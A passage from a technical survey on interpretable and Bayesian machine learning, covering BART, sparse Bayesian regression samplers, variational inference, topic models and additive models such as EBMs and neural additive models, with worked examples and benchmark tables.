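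MAPTree's trees were either more accurate than those from CART, GOSDT and other methods, or similarly accurate and smaller. It needed no tuning, and the results depended little on α and β, which is convenient but gives the user little control over tree size. Raising λ in GOSDT gives a smaller tree, whereas MAPTree's prior penalises each split by a fixed amount, however many cases there are. As the data grow, ever smaller improvements in fit therefore justify another leaf.

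### BART: many trees and a measure of uncertainty

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) also use sampling, but they model the outcome as a sum of many small trees, usually 200, instead of a single tree. In each round, the sampler updates the trees one at a time. It subtracts the predictions of all the other trees from the outcomes, proposes one change to the tree to fit what is left, and then draws new values for the leaves. After about 1,000 warm-up rounds, it saves the whole sum in each of the next 1,000 rounds. The average of these sums is the prediction, and their spread measures the uncertainty. Researchers often use BART to estimate the effects of treatments and policies, where they need a measure of uncertainty.

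Mixing is less of a problem for BART than for a single tree, but it is still a problem. Tan and colleagues proved that if the true pattern is a sum of separate effects, one per input, and BART has no more trees than there are effects, the time to reach the best solutions grows at least as fast as √n. With far more trees, the mixing time stops growing with n, because the sampler can build a better solution in the spare trees before shrinking the old ones, though the proof needs an impractically large number of trees. In their simulations on six datasets, convergence got worse with more data. Using more trees reduced this problem, as did flattening the likelihood, which makes the sampler more likely to accept a temporarily worse fit.

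The long runs also make BART slow. Petrillo (2024), in *Very Fast Bayesian Additive Regression Trees on GPU*, rewrote it for graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs handle trees of different shapes poorly, so the program stores each tree in a fixed-size table with room for five levels and performs the same operations on every tree, whatever its shape. By extrapolation, it is up to 500 times faster than the best earlier program on datasets of about ten million cases or more. A better implementation for ordinary processors accounts for a factor of five, and the GPU for a factor of 100. The gain is much smaller on small datasets.

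Even so, BART was slower than XGBoost, a popular black-box method that also adds up many trees but builds them one after another without sampling. On a physics dataset with 11 million cases, BART took 74 seconds and XGBoost took 1.6, both on a GPU. With default settings, their errors were about the same on three of six large datasets, while BART had higher errors on two and XGBoost on one. When Petrillo used 2,000 trees for BART and the number for XGBoost was set automatically, XGBoost was more accurate on five of the six.

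BART's main advantage is therefore its uncertainty estimates, which depend on convergence. Petrillo writes that in most problems the tree structures do not converge. The leaf values still vary from round to round, which may be enough for good predictions, but the intervals can be too narrow. In one published example Petrillo cites, intervals that should have contained the true average 90% of the time did so only 54% of the time.

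Unlike a single decision tree, a BART model is a black box. Each of its trees is small, usually with fewer than ten leaves, but none means much alone because each only corrects what the other 199 leave unexplained. To work out one prediction by hand, someone would have to follow 200 paths, add up the results, and repeat this for each of the 1,000 saved sums of trees.

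## Bayesian inference for models with thousands of parameters or more

BART gives useful intervals, but the model itself is unreadable. A linear model can stay readable even with thousands of inputs if only a few of them matter, and its posterior shows how sure we can be about which ones do. Genetic studies and hospital records often have tens of thousands of inputs, and standard methods can take more than a week to compute the posterior for data of that size.

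### Two priors for sparse models

The spike-and-slab prior treats each input as either in the model or out of it:

βⱼ = 0, with probability 1 − ρ

βⱼ ~ N(0, ν²), with probability ρ

The spike is the lump of probability at exactly zero, and the slab is the wide distribution for the inputs that matter. With p inputs there are 2ᵖ possible models, one for each subset, and the posterior gives each a probability. The posterior inclusion probability of input j is the sum of the probabilities of all the subsets that contain it.

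Suppose a clinic measures blood pressure with two devices whose readings almost coincide, and blood pressure affects the outcome. The posterior might look like this:

| Inputs in the model | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| Device 1 only | 48% |
| Device 2 only | 48% |
| Both | 4% |
| Neither | practically 0 |

An exact best-subset search would return a single subset, so the reader wouldn't learn that the other device would do just as well. The posterior shows that blood pressure certainly matters and that the two devices are equally likely choices. The reader needs the joint probabilities to see this, because each device's inclusion probability of 52% could, on its own, also mean that the effect of blood pressure is in doubt.

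The horseshoe prior has no spike. Bhadra, Datta and colleagues (2017), in *Lasso Meets Horseshoe*, describe it as a normal distribution whose width varies from one coefficient to the next:

βⱼ ~ N(0, λⱼ²τ²), with λⱼ ~ C⁺(0, 1)

All the coefficients share τ, which is small when few inputs matter and pulls them all towards zero. Each coefficient also has its own λⱼ, which can be large enough to offset a small τ. C⁺(0, 1) is the half-Cauchy distribution, with density 2/(π(1 + λ²)) for positive λ. Half of its values are below 1, but about 6% are above 10 and 0.6% above 100, so a few very large coefficients are plausible under this prior.

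The effect is easiest to see when we have one observation yⱼ of each coefficient, with a noise variance of 1. For given λⱼ and τ, the posterior mean of βⱼ is then

(1 − κⱼ) yⱼ, where κⱼ = 1/(1 + λⱼ²τ²)

With τ = 0.1, a coefficient with λⱼ = 1 keeps about 1% of its observed value, and one with λⱼ = 100 keeps 99%. When τ = 1, the prior density of κⱼ is high near 0 and 1 and low in between, which gives the horseshoe its name. The lasso also shrinks small effects, but it takes a fixed amount off the large ones too. The lasso estimate is the MAP estimate under a double-exponential prior. Bhadra and colleagues cite an argument by Castillo and others that the full posterior under that prior is useless for measuring uncertainty.

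Under the horseshoe prior, no coefficient is exactly zero. Bhadra and colleagues use 1 − κⱼ as a stand-in for the inclusion probability and count an input as active if this value is above 0.5. Some practitioners prefer a prior without exact zeros because they think a tiny effect is more realistic than no effect. Readers get a full distribution for each effect, including an interval, but someone has to choose a cut-off to get a short model.

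The horseshoe's main advantage over the spike-and-slab is that its sampler can update all the coefficients together, whereas a spike-and-slab sampler has to switch inputs in and out of the model, usually one at a time.

### Where a Gibbs sampler spends its time

Gibbs sampling is a form of MCMC that redraws one group of unknowns at a time, using the current values of all the others. For a logistic regression with a horseshoe-type prior, each step goes as follows:

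1. Draw τ and all the λⱼ, given the coefficients.
2. Draw one extra number ωᵢ for each observation. Given these numbers, the logistic likelihood has the same form as a normal one.
3. Draw all p coefficients together from a normal distribution with mean Φ⁻¹XᵀΩy′ and covariance Φ⁻¹, where

Φ = XᵀΩX + τ⁻²Λ⁻²

Ω and Λ are diagonal matrices that hold the ωᵢ and the λⱼ, and y′ holds the adjusted outcomes (yᵢ − ½)/ωᵢ.

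The third step takes nearly all the time. Φ is a p × p matrix. With a full data table, forming it takes about np² multiplications, and factorising it takes a number proportional to p³. The sampler has to repeat both in every iteration because Ω, Λ and τ have changed. With 100,000 inputs, Φ would also take up 74.5 gigabytes of memory (Nishimura and Suchard, 2018, *Prior-preconditioned conjugate gradient method for accelerated Gibbs sampling*).

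### A shortcut for genome data

Genetic studies usually have far more inputs than observations. For linear regression, an existing rearrangement of the third step replaces the p × p matrix with a much smaller n × n one:

M = I + τ²XΛ²Xᵀ

Forming M still takes about n²p multiplications. *Bayes Shrinkage at GWAS scale* (Johndrow, Orenstein and Bhattacharya, 2017) avoids most of them by leaving out every input for which λⱼ²τ² is below a threshold, usually 10⁻⁴. Each input adds a term to M proportional to λⱼ²τ². M also includes the identity matrix I, so the term barely changes M when λⱼ²τ² is tiny.

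When the algorithm leaves out an input, it still draws a coefficient for it from a narrow normal distribution around zero and gives it a new λⱼ. The input can therefore return at the next step. In practice the set of active inputs changes considerably from step to step, so the samples can still reflect uncertainty about which inputs belong in the model.

Johndrow and colleagues tested the threshold on simulated data with 1,000 observations and 10,000 inputs, where they could also run the exact sampler. They compared the posterior means and variances of 100 coefficients:

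| Threshold | Correlation with exact means | Correlation with exact variances |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a coarse threshold, the estimates are nearly right but the uncertainty is badly wrong, so checking only the estimates would miss the problem.

The new sampler also mixes better than its predecessor, because it redraws τ, the noise variance and the coefficients as one block. In a simulation with 2,000 observations and 20,000 inputs, the posterior for one moderately important input had two peaks, one of them at zero. The older sampler got stuck at zero after a few thousand steps. The new sampler found both peaks with or without the threshold, and the threshold made it about 50 times more efficient.

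The real dataset covered 2,267 inbred lines of maize and 98,385 genetic markers. The outcome measured how much warm weather a plant needs before it produces silk. Johndrow and colleagues ran the approximate sampler for 30,000 steps and discarded the first 5,000. Because successive steps resemble each other, the remaining 25,000 were worth fewer independent samples, typically about 4,500, and 893 for the worst of the quantities they checked. The sampler produced the equivalent of about 0.24 independent samples per second, which implies a run of roughly five hours.

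Most of the nine largest effects had two-peaked posteriors, so even the strongest candidates might have no effect. The lasso selected largely the same markers, but it gave a single estimate for each without showing this uncertainty.

### Faster sampling for patient records

Databases of patients can have more rows than columns and tens of thousands of both, so an n × n matrix is no help. Nishimura and Suchard avoid forming any large matrix. Their sampler first draws a random vector b with mean XᵀΩy′ and covariance Φ:

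b = XᵀΩy′ + XᵀΩ^(1/2)u + τ⁻¹Λ⁻¹v

Here u and v are lists of independent standard normal numbers, so computing b takes very little work. The sampler then solves Φβ = b. The solution has covariance Φ⁻¹ΦΦ⁻¹ = Φ⁻¹, as the third step requires.

To solve the equation, they use the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it in rounds. Each round multiplies a vector by Φ, and this needs only one multiplication by X and one by Xᵀ. In the worst case the method takes p rounds, which would save nothing. They therefore rescale each coefficient by its prior standard deviation, τλⱼ, a step called preconditioning. It turns Φ into

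I + τ²ΛXᵀΩXΛ

Most of the τλⱼ are close to zero, so the second term is close to zero except in a small block for the few inputs that matter. If this term had rank k, meaning it acted in only k directions, the method would reach the exact solution within k + 1 rounds. The sampler is therefore fastest when the posterior is sparse. In simulations with 10,000 inputs, the method needed fewer rounds when 10 inputs mattered than when 50 did.

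Nishimura and Suchard used the method to compare two drugs that prevent blood clots, dabigatran and warfarin. They had records of 72,489 patients with 22,175 inputs each, and 713 of the patients had bleeding in the gut. One model predicted which drug a patient received, so that they could compare similar patients. The other estimated how the drugs' effect on bleeding varied between patients. Both used the Bayesian bridge, a close relative of the horseshoe. On a 2015 desktop computer with four cores, the times were:

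| Model | Steps | Standard Gibbs sampler | With conjugate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which drug a patient received | 5,500 | 106 hours | 11.4 hours |
| Effect of the drug on bleeding | 11,000 | 212 hours | 11.3 hours |

The standard sampler took about 69 seconds per step for each model. The new one took 7.5 seconds per step for the first model and 3.7 for the second, whose posterior was much sparser. The slowest coefficients mixed poorly in both, yielding the equivalent of only about 100 independent samples.

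Patients on dabigatran had less bleeding on average, but the model showed an exception for those aged 65 to 69 that might be large enough to cancel the benefit. Only two of the model's 22,175 coefficients had a posterior mean above 0.1 in absolute value. But a single posterior sample typically had between 265 and 529 coefficients that large, so the short list appears only after averaging over many samples.

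Nishimura and Suchard warn that setting the small τλⱼ to zero usually gives a poor approximation to their matrix. This doesn't contradict the maize results, because Johndrow and colleagues used a different matrix and data with more inputs than observations. But anyone who wants to use the 10⁻⁴ threshold on data with many observations should test it against an exact sampler first.

### Variational inference

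Even the faster samplers take hours. Variational inference replaces the samples with a simpler distribution, q, and adjusts q until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Write θ for all the unknowns and y for the data. For any value of θ,

log p(y) = log p(y, θ) − log p(θ | y)

Averaging over q, and adding and subtracting log q(θ), gives

log p(y) = E[log p(y, θ) − log q(θ)] + E[log q(θ) − log p(θ | y)]

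The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from the posterior, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals the posterior. The first average on the right is therefore a lower bound on log p(y), known as the evidence lower bound or ELBO. The left side doesn't depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO reduces the divergence by the same amount. We can compute the ELBO from q, the prior and the likelihood, without knowing the posterior.

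The usual simplification, called mean-field, makes q a product of independent factors, q₁(θ₁) × q₂(θ₂) × … . If we hold all the factors but one fixed, the best choice for the remaining one is

log qₖ(θₖ) = E[log p(y, θ)] + constant

with the average taken over the other factors. The algorithm updates each factor in turn until nothing changes. No update can lower the ELBO, but the result may be only a local optimum.

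Ray, Szabó and Clara (2020) point out in *Spike and slab variational Bayes for high dimensional logistic regression* that, for the spike-and-slab prior, this replaces the 2ᵖ model probabilities with p inclusion probabilities. If these are accurate, a reader can use them as they would the exact ones.

Fasano and Rebaudo (2026), in *Mean-field Variational Bayes for Sparse Probit Regression*, apply the idea to yes-or-no outcomes. In their model, the outcome is "yes" when a hidden score, the weighted sum of the inputs plus normal noise, is above zero. The algorithm repeats three updates:

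1. Update the joint normal distribution of all the coefficients, given the expected scores and the current inclusion probabilities wⱼ.
2. Update the expected score of each observation.
3. Update each wⱼ to 1/(1 + e^(−ηⱼ)). Here ηⱼ is the prior log-odds of including input j, plus a measure of how much the input improves the fit beyond what the others already explain.

They compared it with a Gibbs sampler that produced 10,000 samples after a warm-up:

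| Data | Variational | Gibbs sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated: 1,000 observations, 200 inputs | 0.9 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Simulated: 500 observations, 1,000 inputs | 27 seconds | 17 hours |
| Parkinson's disease: 126 voice recordings, 309 inputs | 0.16 seconds | 544 seconds |
| Alzheimer's disease: 333 patients, 9,036 inputs | 27 seconds | Not feasible |

The Alzheimer's run needed a further approximation, which ignores some of the correlations between coefficients.

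### Overconfidence and correlated inputs

Mean-field methods tend to understate uncertainty. The voice recordings show how large the effect can be. The task was to tell whether a patient's voice was acceptable, and the two methods gave very different inclusion probabilities for the same inputs:

| Type of voice measurement | Variational | Gibbs sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 100% | 68% |
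| Variation in harmonics-to-noise ratio | 100% | 56% |
| Shimmer (variation in loudness) | 100% | 51% |

The variational results make all three look like established facts, but the sampler gives the last a probability close to 50%. The variational method selected seven inputs, six of which were among the 24 that the sampler selected.

The variational method's inclusion probabilities were overconfident in the simulations too, but the method selected inputs better than the sampler did. With 1,000 inputs, of which 20 mattered, the variational method found about 18 of the 20 and wrongly included two others. The sampler found 19 but wrongly included about 50. The variational method may not do as well elsewhere, because the simulated inputs were independent, which is the easiest case for mean-field methods, and because Fasano and Rebaudo used variational fits to tune the prior for both methods.

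When inputs are strongly correlated, the approximation can settle on one explanation and ignore the others. In the blood pressure example, a product of independent factors has no way to represent "one device or the other". If both inclusion probabilities were 52%, as in the true posterior, q would give a 23% probability to a model with neither device, and the data rule that out. The divergence is very large when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none. The best mean-field answer is therefore:

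| | True posterior | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Device 1 only | 48% | 92% |
| Device 2 only | 48% | 0% |
| Both | 4% | 8% |
| Inclusion probability of device 1 | 52% | 100% |
| Inclusion probability of device 2 | 52% | 8% |

The same answer with the devices swapped is equally good, so the result depends on where the algorithm starts.

Fasano and Rebaudo reduce the problem. Their joint distribution for the coefficients keeps the correlations between effect sizes, which fully factorised methods lose. But the inclusion indicators are still independent, and they caution against treating their inclusion probabilities as calibrated. They suggest running the algorithm from several starting points and keeping the solution with the highest ELBO. In the blood pressure example both solutions have the same ELBO, so showing the reader both would be more informative.

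Another remedy is to change the factors. SuSiE, a method that Gao Wang, Matthew Stephens and colleagues published in 2020 for genetic data, models the output as a sum of a few single effects. Each effect has its own probability distribution over all the inputs, so the probability for one effect can be split evenly between the two devices. SuSiE can then report the two devices as a set that very probably contains the relevant input.

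*A Symmetric Random Scan Collapsed Gibbs Sampler for Fully Bayesian Variable Selection* (Chung, 2026) returns to sampling. The sampler targets the exact spike-and-slab posterior but updates only a small random subset of inputs at each step, so it may need more steps. It updates inputs more often if they correlate with the outcome, which doesn't bias the result as long as every input has some chance of being updated. In simulations with 100,000 inputs, it found all the relevant ones, and more than 76% of the inputs it selected were relevant.

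Theory supports variational estimates more than variational intervals. Ray and colleagues proved that, under the same conditions on the data as for the exact posterior, their approximation converges to the true coefficients at the best possible rate and doesn't select models much larger than the true one. Their theory favours a slab with heavier tails than the normal distribution, because a normal slab can shrink large effects too much. In four simulations with 250 observations and 500 inputs, their 95% intervals contained the true values of the non-zero coefficients 100%, 94%, 82% and 38% of the time. The 38% came from a test with many small effects, where even exact Bayesian intervals can fail, so the approximation is not the only cause.

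### Topic models

Topic models have far more parameters than the regressions above, and people can still read parts of them. The best known is latent Dirichlet allocation, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003. It describes a collection of documents with two kinds of parameters:

- Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. In a topic about genetics, "gene", "DNA" and "sequence" might have high probabilities.
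- Each document has a share for every topic. An article about the cost of gene therapy might be 60% genetics, 30% economics and 10% other topics.

The model treats each word as the result of two random draws. The first picks a topic according to the document's topic shares, and the second picks a word from that topic. Learning infers the topics and shares from the words. The priors can favour documents with few topics and topics in which few words are common, which makes both easier to read.

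A topic model with 100 topics and a vocabulary of 8,000 words has 800,000 topic parameters, and fitting it to 1.8 million documents adds 180 million topic shares. People usually read only the ten or twenty most probable words in each topic and the largest shares in each document. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable but not simulatable. Whether the word lists make sense is a separate question, which researchers have tested by asking people.

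### Learning topics from millions of documents

Standard variational inference for a topic model goes through every document before it updates the topics. This wastes a lot of work at the start, when the topics are random and the first few thousand documents would be enough to improve them. Stochastic variational inference, which Matthew Hoffman, David Blei and colleagues described in 2013, updates the topics after each document or small batch. It works like the stochastic gradient descent used to train neural networks.

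The algorithm stores a number Cₖw for each topic k and word w, which acts as a count of how often the topic has produced the word. Dividing the counts for a topic by their total gives its word probabilities. For a collection of D documents, each step does the following:

1. Pick a document at random.
2. Keep the topics fixed and fit the factors that belong to this document. For each word w, estimate the share rₖw that came from topic k. This share is larger if the topic is common in the document and the word is common in the topic. Then recompute the document's topic shares from the rₖw, and repeat until they settle.
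3. Work out what the counts would be if the whole collection consisted of D copies of this document. If the word occurs n times, this gives η + D × n × rₖw, where η is a small constant from the prior.
4. Move the stored counts part of the way towards these new ones:

Cₖw ← (1 − s) Cₖw + s (η + D × n × rₖw)

Suppose a collection has 1.8 million articles, and the sampled one contains "election" three times, with 80% of its use attributed to a politics topic. If every article were like this one, the topic's count for "election" would be 3 × 0.8 × 1.8 million, or 4.32 million. This estimate is far too high, because most articles never mention elections. With s = 0.01, the step removes 1% of the old count and adds only 1% of the estimate, about 43,000. Later articles without the word lower the count again. On average each step points in the right direction, and using a batch of several hundred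 documents makes the steps less noisy.

The step size at step t is s = (t + t₀)^(−a), with 0.5 < a ≤ 1. It shrinks slowly enough for the counts to reach any value and fast enough for the noise to average out. Under standard conditions, the algorithm converges to a local optimum of the ELBO. Its memory use depends on the number of topics and the size of the vocabulary, but not on the number of documents, because it can discard a document's own factors after each step.

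Hoffman and colleagues tested the method on about 300,000 articles from *Nature*, 1.8 million from the *New York Times* and 3.8 million from Wikipedia. They measured how well the topics predicted unseen words in documents held back from training. Standard variational inference could handle only a subset of each collection, and stochastic inference on the full collections predicted better. A topic model that infers the number of topics from the data did better than latent Dirichlet allocation.

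These tests show that the method can learn from millions of documents, but they measure how well it predicts, not how readable its topics are. The method also has the weaknesses of mean-field inference. Different starting points can produce different sets of topics, and a reader who sees only one run cannot tell which topics would appear in another.

### Fit first, simplify later

The methods so far express a preference for readable models through a prior that favours few inputs or a limited number of topics. Another option is to fit the most accurate Bayesian model available, called the reference model, and then look for a readable model that makes nearly the same predictions.

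Richard Hahn and Carlos Carvalho developed this approach for linear regression in 2015. They start from a posterior under a prior such as the horseshoe and take its average coefficients, β̄. They then look for a sparse set of coefficients, g, that minimises

(1/n) ‖Xβ̄ − Xg‖² + λ × number of non-zero coefficients in g

This is the best-subset problem again, with the reference model's predictions Xβ̄ in place of the observed outcomes. An exact solver can handle it, although Hahn and Carvalho used a faster approximation related to the lasso. In the blood pressure example, the horseshoe might give each device a coefficient of about 0.5. A summary that gives one device a coefficient of 1 and drops the other makes almost the same predictions. To choose the size of the summary, Hahn and Carvalho compare the accuracy lost at each size with the posterior uncertainty about that accuracy. A user can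 take the smallest model whose loss of accuracy is within that uncertainty.

Homayun Afrabandpey, Tomi Peltola and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of model in 2020. They used Bayesian sums of trees as reference models and single decision trees as summaries. For trees of the same size, this was more accurate than building the size restriction into the prior. The trees also changed less when the training data changed.

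The main argument for fitting a full reference model first and simplifying it afterwards is that this keeps the preference for a short model out of the prior, which should describe beliefs about the world. A doctor may want five inputs because five fit on a card, even though hundreds of factors affect the disease. A prior that allows only five then misrepresents what the doctor believes, and the posterior can be too confident as a result. When the preference is applied after fitting, the same posterior can be used to produce a card for the ward and a longer model for a specialist, without a new fit for each. Simplifying afterwards also reduces the risk of fitting noise, which is a problem for methods such as best-subset selection that search for a short model using the observed outcomes directly. The reference model's predictions have already had much of that noise removed.

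There are also good arguments for putting the preference in the prior. Sometimes sparsity is a real belief, as when a geneticist expects only a few genes to affect a trait. With the preference in the prior, the posterior describes how probable each of the models that people read is. A summary has no posterior of its own, so the uncertainty comes from the reference model. Any fault in the reference model carries over to the summary, including the intervals that are too narrow when BART has not converged. The user also has to fit and check two models instead of one.

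If the summary makes the decisions, it is an interpretable model like any other, and people can test it on new data. It is a post hoc explanation if it only accompanies the reference model's decisions.

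## Additive models with one curve per input

A linear model represents every effect as a straight line, but many real effects bend or jump. The risk of dying from pneumonia, for example, is about the same at age 20 as at 50, rises slowly until about 66 and then climbs steeply. An additive model replaces each straight line with a curve, and people can still read the effects one at a time.

### Reading a prediction off the curves

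A generalised additive model (GAM) has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which is a probability when the outcome is yes or no. The link function g converts it to a scale on which effects add up. For a probability p, that scale is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Each shape function fⱼ is the curve for one input, and β₀ is a constant. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is an ordinary linear or logistic regression. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so a positive value means a higher risk than average.

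Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained an additive model on pneumonia patients, about 10% of whom died. The constant is therefore about −2.2, the log-odds of 10%. Take a patient of 86 with a temperature of 41.6°C, whose other values all contribute zero:

| Term | Value read from the model |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature 41.6°C | about +1.00 |
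| Total | −0.85 |

The predicted risk of death is 1/(1 + e^0.85), or 30%. The effects add up in log-odds, not in probability. Being 86 adds 0.35 to any patient's log-odds, but this raises the risk from 10% to 14% for a patient without a fever and from 23% to 30% for a patient with one.

A single curve can't show an effect that depends on another input. In the pneumonia data, cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients. An extension called GA²M captures such effects by adding pairwise terms fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ), which readers see as heat maps.

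### Boosting with tiny trees

Statisticians originally built the curves from splines, which are smooth joined-up polynomials. Caruana and colleagues found that splines missed details such as sudden jumps. Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs), part of the software package described in *InterpretML* (2019), use decision trees instead. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains the procedure, called cyclic boosting:

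1. Sort the values of each input into bins and start with every curve at zero.
2. Fit a shallow tree to the model's current errors, using only the first input.
3. Multiply the tree's output by a small learning rate and add it to that input's curve.
4. Do the same for each of the other inputs, then return to the first and repeat for many rounds.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and a tree finds that the model's predictions are too low by 0.3 on average for patients over 70. The step raises the age curve by 0.003 above 70. Because each tree uses one input, thousands of trees for age add up to a single step curve with one height per bin. (BART also adds up trees, but its trees mix inputs, so they don't collapse into curves.)

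Boosting reduces the average loss greedily, in small steps. It has no explicit penalty for complexity, so practitioners usually stop when the validation error stops falling. The small steps also help with correlated inputs, because no single input's curve can fit all of a shared effect before the other curves are updated.

Every training round has to visit every input, so training is slow when there are many inputs. Caruana and colleagues trained a model of hospital readmission on 195,901 patients, with 3,956 inputs per patient. They fitted it to ten resamples of the data and averaged the results, which took two to three days on ten computers.

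### One small network per input

A neural additive model (NAM) gives each input its own neural network and adds up the outputs. In one design from *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020), each network has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, or 6,401 parameters. Nobody has to read these parameters, because a network with one input can be plotted as a curve. If age is an input, for example, running its network on every possible age produces a plot that shows exactly how the model uses age.

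Gradient descent trains all the networks together, minimising the average loss plus penalties that discourage large weights and outputs. Ordinary networks tend to produce curves that are too smooth, so Agarwal and colleagues also tried units that compute

h(x) = activation(e^w × (x − b))

Raising w from 3 to 5 increases the slope from 20 to 148, so training can easily create a jump. These units also fit noise easily and need strong penalties.

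The main advantage of NAMs over boosted trees is that gradients pass through them, so they can be part of a larger network. Their main limitation is the number of parameters, which would be about 935 million for networks of this size on a dataset with 146,016 inputs. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes training as intractable when there are many inputs or when networks take pairs of inputs, and adds a layer that learns which inputs to keep.

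### Choosing among 499,500 pairs

With 1,000 inputs there are 1,000 × 999/2 = 499,500 pairs of inputs. Giving every pair a heat map with 256 bins per side would take 33 billion numbers, and giving every pair a small network would take about 3.2 billion. Most additive models therefore include only a few pairs.

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, rank the candidate pairs of inputs with a method called FAST. It starts from a fitted model with one curve per input and computes its residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the predictions. For each pair, it cuts each input once, which divides the cases into four groups, and predicts the average residual in each group. It tries every position for the two cuts and scores the pair by the lowest squared error.

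One pass over the data collects the totals for every combination of bins. FAST then gets the four groups' totals by addition and subtraction, much as MurTree does for the last two levels of a tree. The work for each pair of inputs is proportional to N + b², where N is the number of cases and b is the number of bins per input. Eight bins worked best in the paper's tests.

FAST easily finds the interaction in the exclusive-or data that misled greedy trees. The curves for x₁ and x₂ are flat and the decoy x₃ has a weak effect, so the additive model leaves a total squared error of 24 over the 100 cases. Cutting on x₁ and x₂ together reduces this to about 1, while cutting on either of the other two pairs doesn't reduce it at all.

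Krishnamoorthy (2026) argues in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* that FAST can miss pairs of inputs with weak individual effects. The exclusive-or example suggests that weak individual effects alone don't make FAST miss a pair. A finer checkerboard pattern would be harder to detect, because one cut on each input captures little of it. Still, Krishnamoorthy's alternative, which scores pairs by how much more they reveal together than separately, beat EBMs on datasets with strong interactions and weak individual effects.

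The amount of data is a more serious limit. In a test with 10 inputs and 10,000 cases, FAST ranked all the pairs in under a second and put 10 of the 11 true pairs at the top, while the slowest alternative took almost a week. But with 100 inputs, which form 4,950 pairs, FAST needed a million cases to reach an average precision of 0.7, where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one. With 1,000 inputs, most datasets will be too small for a reliable ranking.

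After ranking the pairs, the usual method keeps the single-input curves fixed and fits heat maps for the top pairs to the residuals. The pneumonia model used 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, a number chosen by cross-validation. FAST is still used, for example in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026). How much the pairs help depends on the data. Lou and colleagues found that adding pairs reduced the error rate from 17.8% to 8.6% on a letter-recognition task, but only from 5.1% to 4.8% on spam.

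### Factorising the pairs

SPAM (scalable polynomial additive models) includes every pair without listing them. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, start from the following form:

score = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ (uᵢ₁x₁ + uᵢ₂x₂ + … + uᵢₚxₚ)²

The number of terms in the last sum, r, is called the rank. Expanding a square produces the products of all pairs of inputs. For example, (x₁ + 2x₂)² = x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 4x₂². The weight on xⱼxₖ is 2Σᵢ λᵢuᵢⱼuᵢₖ, so a reader can calculate the weight of any pair from the stored numbers. With 1,000 inputs and a rank of 100, the pairwise part has 100,100 parameters, and the work per prediction grows with r × p instead of p².

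The saving comes from assuming that the pairs' weights share a limited number of patterns. If the true interactions are unrelated to one another, the rank has to be much higher.

Products of small numbers are even smaller, so SPAM takes the square root of each input's size before multiplying inputs in pairs. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.6 then give a product of about 0.55 instead of 0.30. Stochastic gradient descent minimises the total loss plus a penalty on the parameters.

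The largest test by number of inputs used 146,016 inputs and 18,828 newsgroup posts. SPAM assigned 84.7% of posts to the right one of 20 groups, compared with 82.4% for a linear model without pairs. However, this version of SPAM uses straight lines and products of inputs, not curves. A second version first passes each input through a small network, as a NAM does, but Dubey and colleagues report no result for it on this dataset, so their results don't show how well curves work with this many inputs.

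The version with curves underfitted a forest-cover dataset, classifying 78% of cases correctly with pairwise interactions. It reached 94% only with three-way interactions and eight networks per input, and a single heat map cannot show a three-way interaction.

### Keeping the number of curves small

An ordinary boosted model can ignore a useless input, but an EBM gives every input at least one curve. Dahlmann, Greenwell and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, remove the surplus after training. They treat the height of each fitted curve as a new input and run a lasso on these inputs, with no negative weights allowed:

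minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼfⱼ(xᵢⱼ))² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ, with every βⱼ ≥ 0

Any curve with a weight of zero drops out of the model, and the others keep their shape but change in height. On data from 1,822 patients with the nerve disease ALS, this reduced the model from 379 terms to 19, with little change in test error. The true error may be slightly higher, because λ was chosen on the same test data.

SPAM can use an L1 penalty on the numbers uᵢⱼ. In a bird-identification task with 278 attributes, keeping 6% of the possible pairs was enough for competitive accuracy, but that still leaves about 2,300 pairs, too many to read. Caruana and colleagues instead kept all 4,456 terms in the readmission model and sorted them by their contribution to one prediction. Often fewer than 100 terms mattered for a given patient. Sorting makes single predictions readable but doesn't show how the whole model behaves.

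### What the uncertainty bands mean

The error bars on the pneumonia curves show how much each curve varied across 100 resamples of the patients. Bayesian additive models compute a posterior for the curves instead.

Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, use the Laplace approximation. After training, it replaces the posterior over each network's weights with a normal distribution centred on the trained values. The distribution is narrow in directions where changing the weights quickly makes the fit worse. Treating the network as linear in its weights near those values gives

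variance of fⱼ at x = J(x) Σⱼ J(x)ᵀ

where J(x) lists how much the curve's height at x changes with each weight, and Σⱼ is the covariance matrix of the weights. The plotted band extends two standard deviations on each side. If the model and the approximation are right, the true height at a given x lies inside the band with a probability of about 95%. The band is wide where there are few cases. It describes uncertainty about the curve, not how much individual patients differ from one another.

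For a network with 6,401 weights, Σⱼ would have 41 million entries, so Bouchiat and colleagues store a compressed version. They also ignore correlations between different inputs' networks, which can make the bands too narrow. For example, with a weak prior and two straight-line effects whose inputs have a correlation of 0.95, the correct band would be about 3.2 times as wide as theirs.

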